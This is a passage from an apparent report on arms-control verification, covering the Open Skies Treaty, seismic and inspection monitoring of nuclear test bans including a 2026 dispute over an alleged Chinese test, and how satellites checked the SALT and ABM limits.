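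Twenty-four states signed the Open Skies Treaty in Helsinki in March 1992. Russia and Belarus took nine years to ratify it, so it did not come into force until 1 January 2002.

Each state had to accept a set number of flights a year, called its passive quota. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for larger European states such as Germany and France, and 2 for Portugal. A state could not make more flights in total than it had to accept, and no single state could take more than half of another's quota. The parties agreed each year who would fly over whom. In the first distribution, the United States received eight flights over Russia and Belarus, and those two states together received four over the United States.

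The Government of Canada's text of the *Treaty on Open Skies* (2002) sets out the steps of a flight:

- The observing state gives at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival, to the host and to every other party.
- After landing, it hands over its planned route. The host has four hours to accept the route or propose changes, but no change may put any part of its territory out of view.
- The flight starts at least 24 hours after the observing state submits the route, and finishes within 96 hours of its arrival.
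- After landing, officials from both sides watch as the crew seals the film. Each side gets a set of the images, and any other party may ask for copies.

These periods were a compromise between surprise and privacy. According to the Congressional Research Service, three days was long enough for a host to suspend a sensitive exercise. But the host learned the route only after the team arrived, so it did not have time to hide large forces along it.

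The aircraft could carry ordinary cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and radar, all of types that any party could buy. Ground resolution could be no better than 30 centimetres for the cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared and three metres for radar. Such images would show tanks at a base but not the details of their equipment. The treaty banned devices for recording electronic signals.

Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that limits like these are not enough by themselves, because the watched state will assume the worst unless it can confirm that the equipment collects only what the two sides agreed. Under the Open Skies rules, all parties could take part in certifying each type of aircraft and its sensors, and the host could inspect the plane before takeoff. Covers that opened only from the outside blocked the sensors on the way in and out. During the flight,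 the host's monitors sat on board, normally with one at each sensor station. They could check the altitude, which mattered because a camera captures more detail from lower down.

The host could do none of this with a U-2. Its only choices were to protest or to shoot.

### Disputes over restricted areas

The parties made more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2020. Most went smoothly, but Russia restricted access in a few places, and the resulting disputes did lasting damage.

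One dispute concerned Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 Russia limited flights there to 500 kilometres, after a long Polish flight that it said had disrupted air traffic. The United States replied that the treaty set a maximum distance for each airfield and did not allow a host to add a lower regional limit, and it later restricted Russian flights over Hawaii in response. When the United States announced its withdrawal in 2020, it complained that Russia was preventing flights over Kaliningrad (The Moscow Times, 2020). This was an overstatement, because Kaliningrad is only about 200 kilometres across and a 500-kilometre flight could still cover much of it, though the limit made it harder to cover the whole territory in one flight.

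One dispute under the Open Skies Treaty was about sovereignty over parts of Georgia, so better monitoring technology could not have resolved it. The treaty barred flights within ten kilometres of the border of any state that had not joined. Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, as independent states, and applied the rule along their borders. Most other parties regarded both regions as part of Georgia, which had joined, so they thought the rule did not apply. Georgia stopped accepting Russian flights, and the dispute prevented the parties from agreeing on flight quotas for 2018.

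In September 2019 Russia also refused to let a joint American and Canadian flight pass over a large military exercise, citing safety. This was perhaps the most serious restriction, since one of the treaty's main purposes was to reveal unusual military activity.

### Whether the flights were worth having

The United States and Russia both had satellites before the treaty was signed, and most observers expected the flights to give them little new information. Supporters of the treaty pointed to its value for other European states, most of which had no reconnaissance satellites. John Hawes, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the flights would give most of these states their first hard information of this kind. They could choose what to photograph and did not have to trust what a larger ally told them.

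Open Skies images were also easier to share than secret satellite pictures. A government that uses a secret satellite picture to accuse a neighbour may have to reveal how good its satellites are, or ask others to take its word, as the CIA did over the Bison bombers. Under Open Skies, every party already knew how good the cameras were and could obtain its own copy of an image. But the treaty allowed the images to be used only for its own purposes and gave only the parties a right to them.

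Commercial satellites weakened both arguments. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that companies sell images with a resolution of 25 centimetres, slightly better than the treaty allowed. Aircraft kept some advantages, since they could fly beneath cloud and did not follow a predictable orbit. A flight could also send a political message. In December 2018 the United States and several allies flew over Ukraine, mostly to show support after Russia had seized three Ukrainian naval vessels shortly before.

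When the Senate considered the treaty in the early 1990s, some members doubted that the benefits would justify the cost of the aircraft, and by 2020 the American planes were old and needed replacing. Critics also argued that Russia gained more from the flights because its satellites were poorer. Senior officers told Congress in 2016 that Russia's new digital cameras would help it map American bases, ports and other infrastructure.

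The objection about cost is the stronger of the two. Russian aircraft did collect useful intelligence, but collecting information was the purpose of the treaty, and the United States had agreed to the cameras and had its own monitors on board. The United States also flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over it. But it had the best satellites in the world and was paying for pictures that mainly helped its allies. Whether that was worthwhile depended on how much it valued its allies having the pictures.

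### The withdrawals and what remains

The United States gave notice in May 2020 and left the treaty on 22 November. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo accused Russia of turning the treaty into "a tool of intimidation and threat". Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass images of its territory to Washington. The sharing of images had attracted smaller states to the treaty, but Russia feared that the United States would go on receiving the pictures through its allies while Russian aircraft could no longer fly over America. Russia did not get the assurances it wanted, and this became one reason for it to leave. President Putin signed the law on withdrawal in June 2021, as Isachenkov reported in *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty* (2021), and Russia left that December.

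The treaty still operates among the other members. In 2026 Bosnia and Herzegovina's defence ministry announced at least three flights over the country. Avaz's *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom* reported that a German Airbus was due in May with representatives of four other states. RTV Slon's *Ministarstvo odbrane BiH najavilo nadzorni let* reported that a Turkish aircraft was due in June with British and Slovak delegations, and its *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* reported that a Romanian one was due in September. Each time the ministry told residents not to be alarmed and said that Bosnian specialists would inspect the sensors before take-off. Such flights keep crews trained and may still build some trust in the Balkans, but members can no longer use the treaty to observe Russia, the country most of them would want to watch.

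## Nuclear test bans: distant sensors and the dispute over inspections

Closed monitoring partly suits a test ban because seismographs in other countries can record an underground nuclear explosion without the testing state's consent. But they also record earthquakes and mine blasts, and the smaller the event, the harder it is to tell what caused it. For decades the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of unexplained tremors, while the Soviet Union feared that the inspectors would spy.

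### How seismographs detect a test

An explosion squeezes the rock around it and sends out P waves, which pass through the earth much as sound passes through air. The P stands for "primary", because these waves arrive first. Surface waves follow more slowly, like ripples across a lake. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain how seismologists calculate an event's magnitude from its P waves:

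m = log(A/T) + C

A is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, T is the length of one wave cycle, and C corrects for the distance to the station. Seismologists average the results from many stations. They then estimate the explosion's yield, the energy it released, from a formula based on past explosions of known size:

m = a + b log q + correction

Here q is the yield in kilotons (thousands of tonnes of TNT), and the correction allows for differences in rock between test sites. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. If b is 0.75, for example, overestimating the magnitude by 0.2 makes a 150-kiloton test look like one of about 277 kilotons.

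Analysts tell an explosion from an earthquake by comparing the strength of different seismic waves. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so its P waves are strong relative to its surface waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces more sideways motion and stronger surface waves. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) notes that this comparison is fairly easy for a 150-kiloton explosion, which releases about as much energy as a magnitude 5.5 earthquake.

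The comparison is much harder for small events. A 1-kiloton test has a seismic magnitude of roughly 4. Below that, surface waves may be too faint to measure, and only stations within about 1,600 kilometres record the event well. According to the National Academies, analysts must also sort through tens of thousands of small background events a year, and the usual methods do not distinguish some small explosions from earthquakes.

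A state can also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, so that less of the energy reaches the rock. Specialists call this decoupling. The United States and the Soviet Union both tried it during the Cold War, and it weakens the signal, though less in hard rock than in salt. However, a state could not be sure how much of the signal would escape. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that a 2012 National Academies study considered this uncertainty a difficult technical problem for anyone hoping to cheat.

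Seismographs cannot show that an explosion was nuclear. For that, analysts look for radioactive gases such as xenon, which may leak out of the ground. Factories that make medical isotopes also release radioactive xenon, so analysts need weather models to trace a sample back to its source.

### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 a Conference of Experts in Geneva outlined a monitoring system for a complete test ban, combining checks for radioactivity with seismographs on the parties' territory. Corden recounts that further research showed underground tests were harder to monitor than the experts had expected. The United States insisted on inspections of events that could not be identified by seismograph. The Soviet Union maintained that inspections were unnecessary but at times accepted a few. A senator was still describing the same disagreement in the Congressional Record in 1973.

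The two sides came closest to agreement in early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither came from a seismologist.

A simple calculation illustrates the difference between three and seven inspections. Suppose that seismographs left 50 unexplained events on Soviet territory each year, and that the United States chose which to inspect at random. If one of the 50 was a secret test, three inspections would give a 6% chance of visiting its site and seven would give 14%. If ten were secret tests, the chance of visiting at least one would be about 50% with three inspections and 81% with seven. Seven is clearly better, especially against a series of tests, but American officials still had to judge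 whether a 50% risk of exposure would be enough to deter Moscow.

Soviet fear of espionage, an example of the transparency–security trade-off, explains why Moscow wanted few inspections. It explains less well why the talks failed when the two sides were so close. Khrushchev had already accepted some foreign inspectors, and four more visits a year would probably not have exposed much more. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The procedures may have mattered more than the number of inspections, because what inspectors can learn depends heavily on where they may go and what they may bring.

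The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed that August, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Each side could detect the banned tests with its own instruments, so neither had to admit inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this was a closed deal, covering only the tests that the two governments could monitor from outside. Both countries went on testing underground for almost three more decades.

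### The 150-kiloton limit and the measurements of 1988

In 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismographs outside the testing country could easily detect explosions of this size, but it was hard to measure their yield accurately enough to know whether they exceeded the limit.

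Van der Vink and Paine show that the 150-kiloton limit had little to do with monitoring. The head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon arrived in Moscow proposing 100. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the American proposal to 150 because the defence secretary insisted. Seismographs could have monitored any of the three levels, but 150 interfered least with American weapons development.

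The US government later described Soviet violations of the 150-kiloton limit as "likely". Much of the evidence depended on how seismologists corrected for local rock. The hot rock beneath the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves more than the rock beneath the Soviet sites does, so a formula based on Nevada tests made Soviet explosions look too large. American seismologists had known about this problem since the 1960s. When they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, they got an estimate of 300 kilotons. With the best available correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but van der Vink and Paine found that random measurement error could account for all of them.

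Exchanging test data could have reduced the uncertainty about Soviet yields much earlier. The treaty required each side to provide yields and other data for two tests in each distinct testing area, which would have let the other side calibrate its instruments. But the exchange was due only after ratification, and the Senate had not approved the treaty, partly because some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests. The two sides did not exchange the data until June 1988.

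That year the two countries also carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which scientists from each side measured the yield of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. After further talks on inspections and measurements, the Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it came into force that December. The experiment is an example of open monitoring making closed monitoring more accurate, because known yields at a site help analysts interpret distant seismic records of other tests there. At sites without known yields, seismic estimates of a test's yield can still be wrong by a factor of about two.

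### The comprehensive treaty and its network

Work on monitoring a complete ban continued while governments disagreed about whether to have one. Starting in 1976, the Group of Scientific Experts, an international group in Geneva, spent two decades developing and testing a shared monitoring system. Daley considers the group an imperfect model for AI but credits it with concepts that negotiators later wrote into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

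The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. It has 179 parties but is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine whose ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

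The monitoring network has been operating for years anyway. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna had certified 307 of a planned 337 facilities by February 2026, according to the CTBTO (2026). The full network will have:

- 170 seismic stations, of which 50 send data continuously and 120 mainly help to analyse events that the others have detected
- 11 stations that listen for sound in the oceans
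- 60 stations that listen for very low-pitched sound in the atmosphere
- 80 stations that sample the air for radioactivity, with 16 laboratories to support them

The network has features of both kinds of monitoring. Each station needs its host's consent, and a host can cut off the data. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, notes an American complaint in 2020 that China had blocked access to data from its stations. But stations in neighbouring countries would still record a large test, so withdrawing cooperation only makes the network less sensitive.

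The United States also detects tests with its own satellites, seismographs and air-sampling aircraft, which are better than the international network. The National Academies still consider the network useful to the United States, partly because American officials can discuss its evidence with other governments without revealing what their own instruments recorded.

The treaty also provides for inspections, but only once it is in force. Any party could then request one after a suspicious event, using evidence from the network or its own technical means. The treaty encourages the requesting party to ask the suspected state for an explanation first. At least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's Executive Council would have to approve the inspection. A team of up to 40 inspectors could then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for radioactive gases, aftershocks and signs of digging,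 and could eventually drill for samples.

Under Khrushchev's offer, the United States would have had three inspections a year to use as it chose. The 1996 treaty sets no annual number, but a state requesting an inspection must win a council vote each time. The vote protects states from frivolous requests, but a state with enough allies on the council could escape inspection.

The CTBTO has rehearsed such a search three times: in Kazakhstan in 2008, in Jordan in 2014 and in Namibia in October and November 2026. Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026) reported that the Namibian exercise brought together nearly 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment to investigate an imaginary test. The CTBTO's *Lessons learned to action* describes inspections as a way to refute unfounded accusations as well as to confirm real tests.

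### North Korea's tests and the accusation against China

The network is good at detecting tests of moderate size. The 2012 National Academies study found that it could detect ordinary underground explosions of less than 1 kiloton anywhere in the world, and the organisation now puts the detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT. The network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017, including one that was probably below 1 kiloton. Baker knows of no major failure by the network.

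North Korea announced its tests and made little effort to hide them, so they show that the network can detect an open test but not how well it would detect a concealed one. If every station missed a test, the network's record would not show the failure.

Detection limits also vary by place. Analysts can search for a weak signal by comparing new recordings with those of an earlier event at the same spot, since waves that travel the same path have similar shapes. Liang cites an estimate that this method could detect explosions of a few tonnes or less at known test sites. But routine processing misses many small events. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) estimates that the network's catalogue for a region of western China and its surroundings is complete only above about magnitude 4.

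These limits became important in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of muffling its tests to hide them. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported further details from another American official, Christopher Yeaw. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away at Lop Nur, China's test site, and Yeaw said there was very little possibility that it was anything but an explosion.

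Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, at first said the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test. He later confirmed that it had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but said they were far below the 500-tonne level and that the data could not show what had caused them. The two statements are consistent, because a network can record a tremor without showing what caused it.

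Ben Dando, a seismologist at NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, found that the mix of waves fitted an explosion. But the signal was weak and only one station recorded it, and Dando thought an earthquake was still possible. China denied the accusation and said Washington wanted a pretext to resume its own tests, which President Trump had announced a few months earlier.

Satellite images were also inconclusive. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnels taken in March 2020 and three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They note that the test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site or left no visible trace.

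An inspection would be the obvious next step, but the treaty does not allow one until it enters into force. Even then, inspectors would first have to decide where to go. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA), notes that the network's estimated positions for the two events are well over 100 kilometres from the test site. The positions are also about 60 kilometres apart, so a square inspection area of 1,000 square kilometres, which is about 32 kilometres across, could not include both. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, adds that the years since the alleged test make it harder to investigate.

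The available evidence neither confirms nor disproves the American accusation, because the weak signal could have come from a tiny explosion, a larger muffled one or an earthquake. American intelligence agencies may have better evidence, but other governments would have to take their word for it.

### Who decides what is adequate

Gallagher's 1999 book *The Politics of Verification* follows the American debate over test bans from Eisenhower to Clinton. She argues that the assumptions behind US verification policy made it harder to reach stable agreements on significant limits. As Daley summarises her case, instruments can show how likely a cheater is to be caught, but politicians must decide how much risk a country should accept. Some of them use technical doubts to block agreements they oppose for other reasons.

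Daley illustrates the argument with the dispute over muffled explosions. Muffling was a real technique, but its importance depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the construction work and the other signs a cheater would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed conditions that favoured the cheater, and treated any remaining chance of successful cheating as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test and how much a state would lose if caught. Both sides made technical claims, but the science alone could not establish how much risk of undetected cheating was acceptable.

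Events in the 1980s support her argument. The Soviet Union stopped testing for 19 months from August 1985 and offered to stop permanently if the United States did too. The Reagan administration refused, and said openly that further limits were against American interests. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that this opposition, rather than poor monitoring, was the main obstacle to a ban. They were not neutral, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. But an administration that wanted to keep testing would have had little reason to accept a ban even with perfect monitoring.

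Others think technical limits were decisive. The 1963 treaty supports this view, because it banned the tests that each side could detect from outside and left out those it could not reliably identify. In 1999 the CIA concluded that it could not monitor very small Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance with the comprehensive treaty. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that congressional staff learned of this before the Senate leadership scheduled a vote. The Senate rejected the treaty, though senators also argued about whether the United States could maintain its weapons without testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

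Supporters of this view also argue that tests too small to detect can still matter. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, quotes a former head of an American weapons laboratory, who warned of an "intolerable disadvantage" if only the United States refrained from such tests. The 2012 National Academies study partly supports this argument. It found that explosions below 100 tonnes could help with safety tests and some simple low-yield weapons, and that those between 100 tonnes and 1 kiloton could help improve weapon designs.

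The technical argument is strongest for 1963, when seismologists could not reliably identify many underground events, and it has weakened as monitoring has improved. In 1988 testimony in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists, an expert judged that stations outside a country could monitor tests above 10 kilotons with high confidence. Today the dispute is mostly about explosions of less than 1 kiloton. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but better instruments have clearly not ended the dispute, and critics now base their objections on much smaller possible violations.

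This is partly because the treaty bans explosions of every size, so some violations will always be too small to detect. Governments also disagree about what it bans. The United States interprets it as forbidding any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, and Liang reports that all the negotiating states shared this understanding. Rodgers and Bermudez reply that the text contains no agreed definition and that the boundary is technically hard to draw.

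They suggest that the nuclear powers agree on a definition and let each other visit their test sites. If Washington insists on testing, they would prefer an agreement that permits very small tests, perhaps below 500 tonnes, under open monitoring. Such an agreement would bring the rule closer to what distant instruments can check, as the 1963 treaty did, but it would legalise some of the tests that the 1996 treaty was meant to end.

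## SALT: limits that satellites could check

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969, and in May 1972 President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements. One, usually called SALT I, stopped both countries from building more launchers for long-range missiles. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against such missiles. Neither agreement gave a right to inspections, whereas a similar American proposal that failed in 1964 had required inspectors.

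### The freeze of 1964

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their long-range nuclear forces. Coe and Vaynman describe the plan as a cap, at current levels, on intercontinental and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. Checking a limit on the missiles themselves would have required monitoring the factories, because a new missile can go straight from the factory into a warehouse, where satellites can't see it. The United States therefore asked for extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused.

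American officials were not sure they wanted the inspections either. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Actions*, from a June 1964 meeting of senior officials, lists several basic questions they had not settled, including how to control launchers, how far to restrict research and prototype tests, and whether spot inspections would also need aerial surveillance. The officials decided not to add guidance systems and reentry vehicles to the list of missile parts that the freeze would control. They also asked for a secret annex on how intelligence would help check the freeze and the risk that using it would expose intelligence sources.

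According to records from the same year that Coe and Vaynman cite, inspecting reentry vehicles might have revealed secrets about American warheads and the devices that helped them get past defences. Officials concluded that inspecting the factories was not in the American interest, but that they could not judge Soviet compliance without it. One of them later said that inspecting inventories was "really no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians".

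The Soviet Union had another reason to refuse. It had about 200 intercontinental missiles in 1964 and the United States had more than 800, so a freeze would have kept it far behind. Coe and Vaynman mention this disadvantage only in a footnote. They also report that Moscow once proposed inspecting declared missiles and the plants that made them. The document they cite dates from December 1963, before Johnson announced the freeze, so the offer may have belonged to a different plan. Still, the offer suggests that the Soviet Union did not reject all inspections.

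### How spy satellites became acceptable

The first American satellite to photograph the Soviet Union successfully flew in August 1960, less than four months after a Soviet missile hit Powers's U-2. It belonged to a secret programme called Corona and dropped its film in a capsule, which an aircraft caught in mid-air over the Pacific. That one flight covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together, although the smallest objects in its pictures were about 12 metres across. By September 1961, partly because of Corona, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The lower estimate settled the argument over the "missile gap" that the U-2 had left open.

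Moscow at first treated the satellites as illegal spying. In 1962 Soviet diplomats at the United Nations proposed a ban on using satellites to gather intelligence over foreign countries. But the Soviet Union began flying its own photographic satellites that year, and in 1963 it dropped the demand.

Neither government liked to discuss its spy satellites in public. In June 1972 American officials still worried that openly acknowledging the satellites would disturb Moscow. Jimmy Carter became the first president to officially confirm that the United States took satellite photographs, in October 1978. The phrase "national technical means" was useful partly because it let negotiators protect satellites without naming them.

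### Counting silos, tubes and radars

A State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes "intensive research" into ways of checking an agreement without entering the other side's territory. The negotiators solved much of this problem by limiting launchers instead of missiles because, as Coe and Vaynman point out, American satellites could reliably photograph launchers but not the missiles inside them. This worked for submarines as well as for silos. A submarine takes years to build and must eventually leave its construction hall, after which analysts can count the hatches over its missile tubes.

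The *Interim Agreement* (1972; text from the Federation of American Scientists) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The United States could have up to 710 missile tubes on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. Above 656 tubes for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union, each new tube had to replace an older launcher.

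The agreement gave no number for land-based launchers. American intelligence counted about 1,600 on the Soviet side, finished or under construction, against 1,054 American ones. The Soviet Union did not have to confirm the figure, and the United States could do without confirmation because satellite photographs would show the excavation for any new silo.

Limits on quality were harder to write. The two sides agreed not to increase the dimensions of their silos "significantly", which they took to mean by more than 10–15%. This left it unclear how much bigger a silo could become, because widening one by 15% increases its volume by 32%, and deepening it by 15% as well brings the increase to 52%. The 1979 treaty, SALT II, capped the increase in volume at 32%.

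The agreement also banned converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation would not agree on a definition of "heavy". The United States announced that it would treat as heavy any missile significantly larger than the largest light missile then in service. The Soviet Union did not accept this definition, and it soon began replacing older light missiles with the much larger SS-19. American critics accused it of cheating. The dispute arose because the two governments had never agreed on the rule, not because the satellites had failed. The agreement also did not cover mobile launchers, which satellites could not count reliably. The United States gave up its demand to ban them six days before the signing, and said only that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

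The limits in the ABM Treaty also suited monitoring by satellite. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each country could defend two areas, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles at each. New radars for early warning of a missile attack had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards. Interceptors are fairly small and a state might hide some, but defending the whole country would also require huge radars in the interior, which take years to build. Restricting where radars could go therefore gave each side a long warning if the other prepared such a defence.

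### Promises not to interfere or hide

Both 1972 agreements contain a non-interference clause and a ban on "deliberate concealment measures". These were the first non-interference clauses in an arms treaty, and negotiators repeated them in most later American–Soviet agreements.

The promises banned the use of anti-satellite weapons against satellites that were checking the agreements, but not the weapons themselves, which the Soviet Union went on testing. The ban on concealment did not require changes in "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could keep doing so. This clearly worried the Americans, whose delegation stressed six days before the signing that the ban was important for places where submarines were fitted out or berthed.

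The ABM Treaty also created the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that met in private. Either side could use it to ask about suspicious activity or accidental interference with its satellites, and could offer information of its own. It had no power to order an inspection or give a ruling, but it was useful for sorting out what the satellites had seen:

- In 1973 the United States noticed silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases. Moscow explained that they were launch-control posts, and Washington eventually accepted this.
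- In 1975 the United States complained that a Soviet air-defence radar had been operating during missile tests, which could have meant that the Soviet Union was adapting it for missile defence. The activity soon stopped.
- In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted that it was late in dismantling old launchers, and it finished the work within months.
- The Soviet Union complained about shelters that the United States had placed over its silos during building work. The Americans made them smaller, and SALT II later banned any silo shelter that impeded monitoring.

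Critics were less satisfied. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, puts the launch-control silos first among the alleged Soviet violations. It argues that Washington's insistence on "legalistic defenses" could be self-defeating if officials ignored the political context. This criticism has some merit where the Soviet Union exploited loose wording, as it did with the SS-19. It is weaker for the launch-control silos, because a silo that cannot launch a missile does not count as a launcher.

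### What SALT II added

Brezhnev and Carter signed SALT II in June 1979. It limited each country to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, a ceiling due to fall to 2,250 in 1981. It also set lower ceilings for launchers of missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several targets. Satellites could not count warheads, so the negotiators wrote rules that did not require counting them.

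The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* sets out the rules for counting missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) and their launchers. Once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. Once a type of launcher had launched such a missile, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher. The Soviet Union also agreed to count every launcher at two bases in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as a MIRV launcher, because silos there for single-warhead and multiple-warhead missiles looked much alike.

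A similar rule capped the number of warheads on each missile. A country could not put more reentry vehicles on an existing type of land-based missile than it had already released in tests of that type. A country could also test a missile's movements for releasing a warhead without releasing one, so the treaty capped the number of those movements in future tests as well.

The rule set an upper limit on warheads but did not establish how many were deployed. The United States had tested its Minuteman III missile with seven reentry vehicles but deployed it with no more than three. Its 550 launchers therefore carried at most 1,650 warheads, while seven per missile would have allowed 3,850. The United States promised to stay at three, but Soviet satellites could not have confirmed that it did.

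Bombers needed a different solution, because the same airframe can serve as a bomber, a tanker or a patrol aircraft. SALT II introduced "functionally related observable differences", which are visible features that show whether an aircraft can do a particular job. For example, the Soviet Union used 31 Bison aircraft as tankers, and it agreed to alter them within six months of the treaty's entry into force so that photographs would show they could not carry out a heavy bomber's mission. The difference had to affect what the aircraft could do, so repainting them would not have been enough.

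Many Americans thought the Soviet Backfire bomber could reach the United States, especially if it refuelled in flight, while Moscow insisted it was a medium-range aircraft. Satellite photographs could not settle how far it would fly or how the Soviet Union meant to use it. Brezhnev instead gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the bomber intercontinental range, and confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year.

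The two governments also exchanged figures for their own forces, which the Soviet Union had refused to do in SALT I. In June 1979 the Soviet Union declared 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles, 950 submarine missile tubes and 156 heavy bombers. A Soviet negotiator reportedly remarked that sharing the data repealed four hundred years of Russian history. American intelligence learned little from the figures, but they showed that both sides were counting the same things in the same way.

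The US Senate never voted on SALT II. President Carter asked it to put the treaty aside in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments still said they would respect its limits, and broadly did so until President Reagan abandoned them in 1986.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In the summer of 1983 American satellites photographed an enormous radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. If it was an early-warning radar, both its location and its direction broke the ABM Treaty.

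The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. But it closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars and pointed in a poor direction for watching satellites. The Reagan administration told Congress in January 1984 that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later it dropped that qualifier. In September 1987 the Soviet Union let American congressmen walk around the unfinished buildings, and the next month it suspended the work. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, admitted in October 1989 that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it.

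This was the clearest success of closed monitoring under the SALT agreements. The United States found the radar years before it could have operated, and could make its case from the location and direction alone. A rule that banned radars by their purpose would have been much harder to enforce. Even so, the building was many storeys high and had been under construction for some time before anyone noticed it. Analysts still had to know where to look, even though American satellites could photograph the whole country.

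Finding the radar also did not make Moscow give it up. That took six years and a change of Soviet leadership. The official introduction to the ABM Treaty, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, states that in every case Washington raised, the Soviet activity stopped or new information eased the concern. This is true of Krasnoyarsk only if one ignores the years of dispute before Moscow gave up the radar.

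The military danger was probably small. By later Soviet accounts, planners wanted to close a gap in their early-warning coverage and chose an inland site because building in the far north would have been slower and more expensive. The ABM Treaty outlived the Soviet Union. It lapsed on 13 June 2002 after the United States withdrew, according to *ABM Treaty* by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks.

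### Encrypted signals and spare missiles

Missile tests caused a longer dispute. During a test flight, a missile broadcasts measurements such as acceleration and fuel pressure to its engineers. American antennas on land, ships and aircraft also recorded these signals, which are called telemetry. Acceleration was especially useful because it equals thrust divided by mass. If the stage that releases the warheads has constant thrust, and its acceleration rises by 5% when it releases something, it must have lost about 4.8% of its mass. Analysts could repeat this calculation for each release to estimate how many reentry vehicles a missile carried and how much each one weighed.

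The United States lost two important listening posts in the Iranian revolution of 1979, just as it was finishing SALT II. The Soviet Union had also begun to encrypt some of its telemetry. SALT II allowed encryption in general but banned it "whenever such denial impedes verification". This was a compromise between the need for verification and each side's reasonable wish to protect details that had nothing to do with the treaty. But the treaty didn't say which measurements each side had to leave readable, or who would decide.

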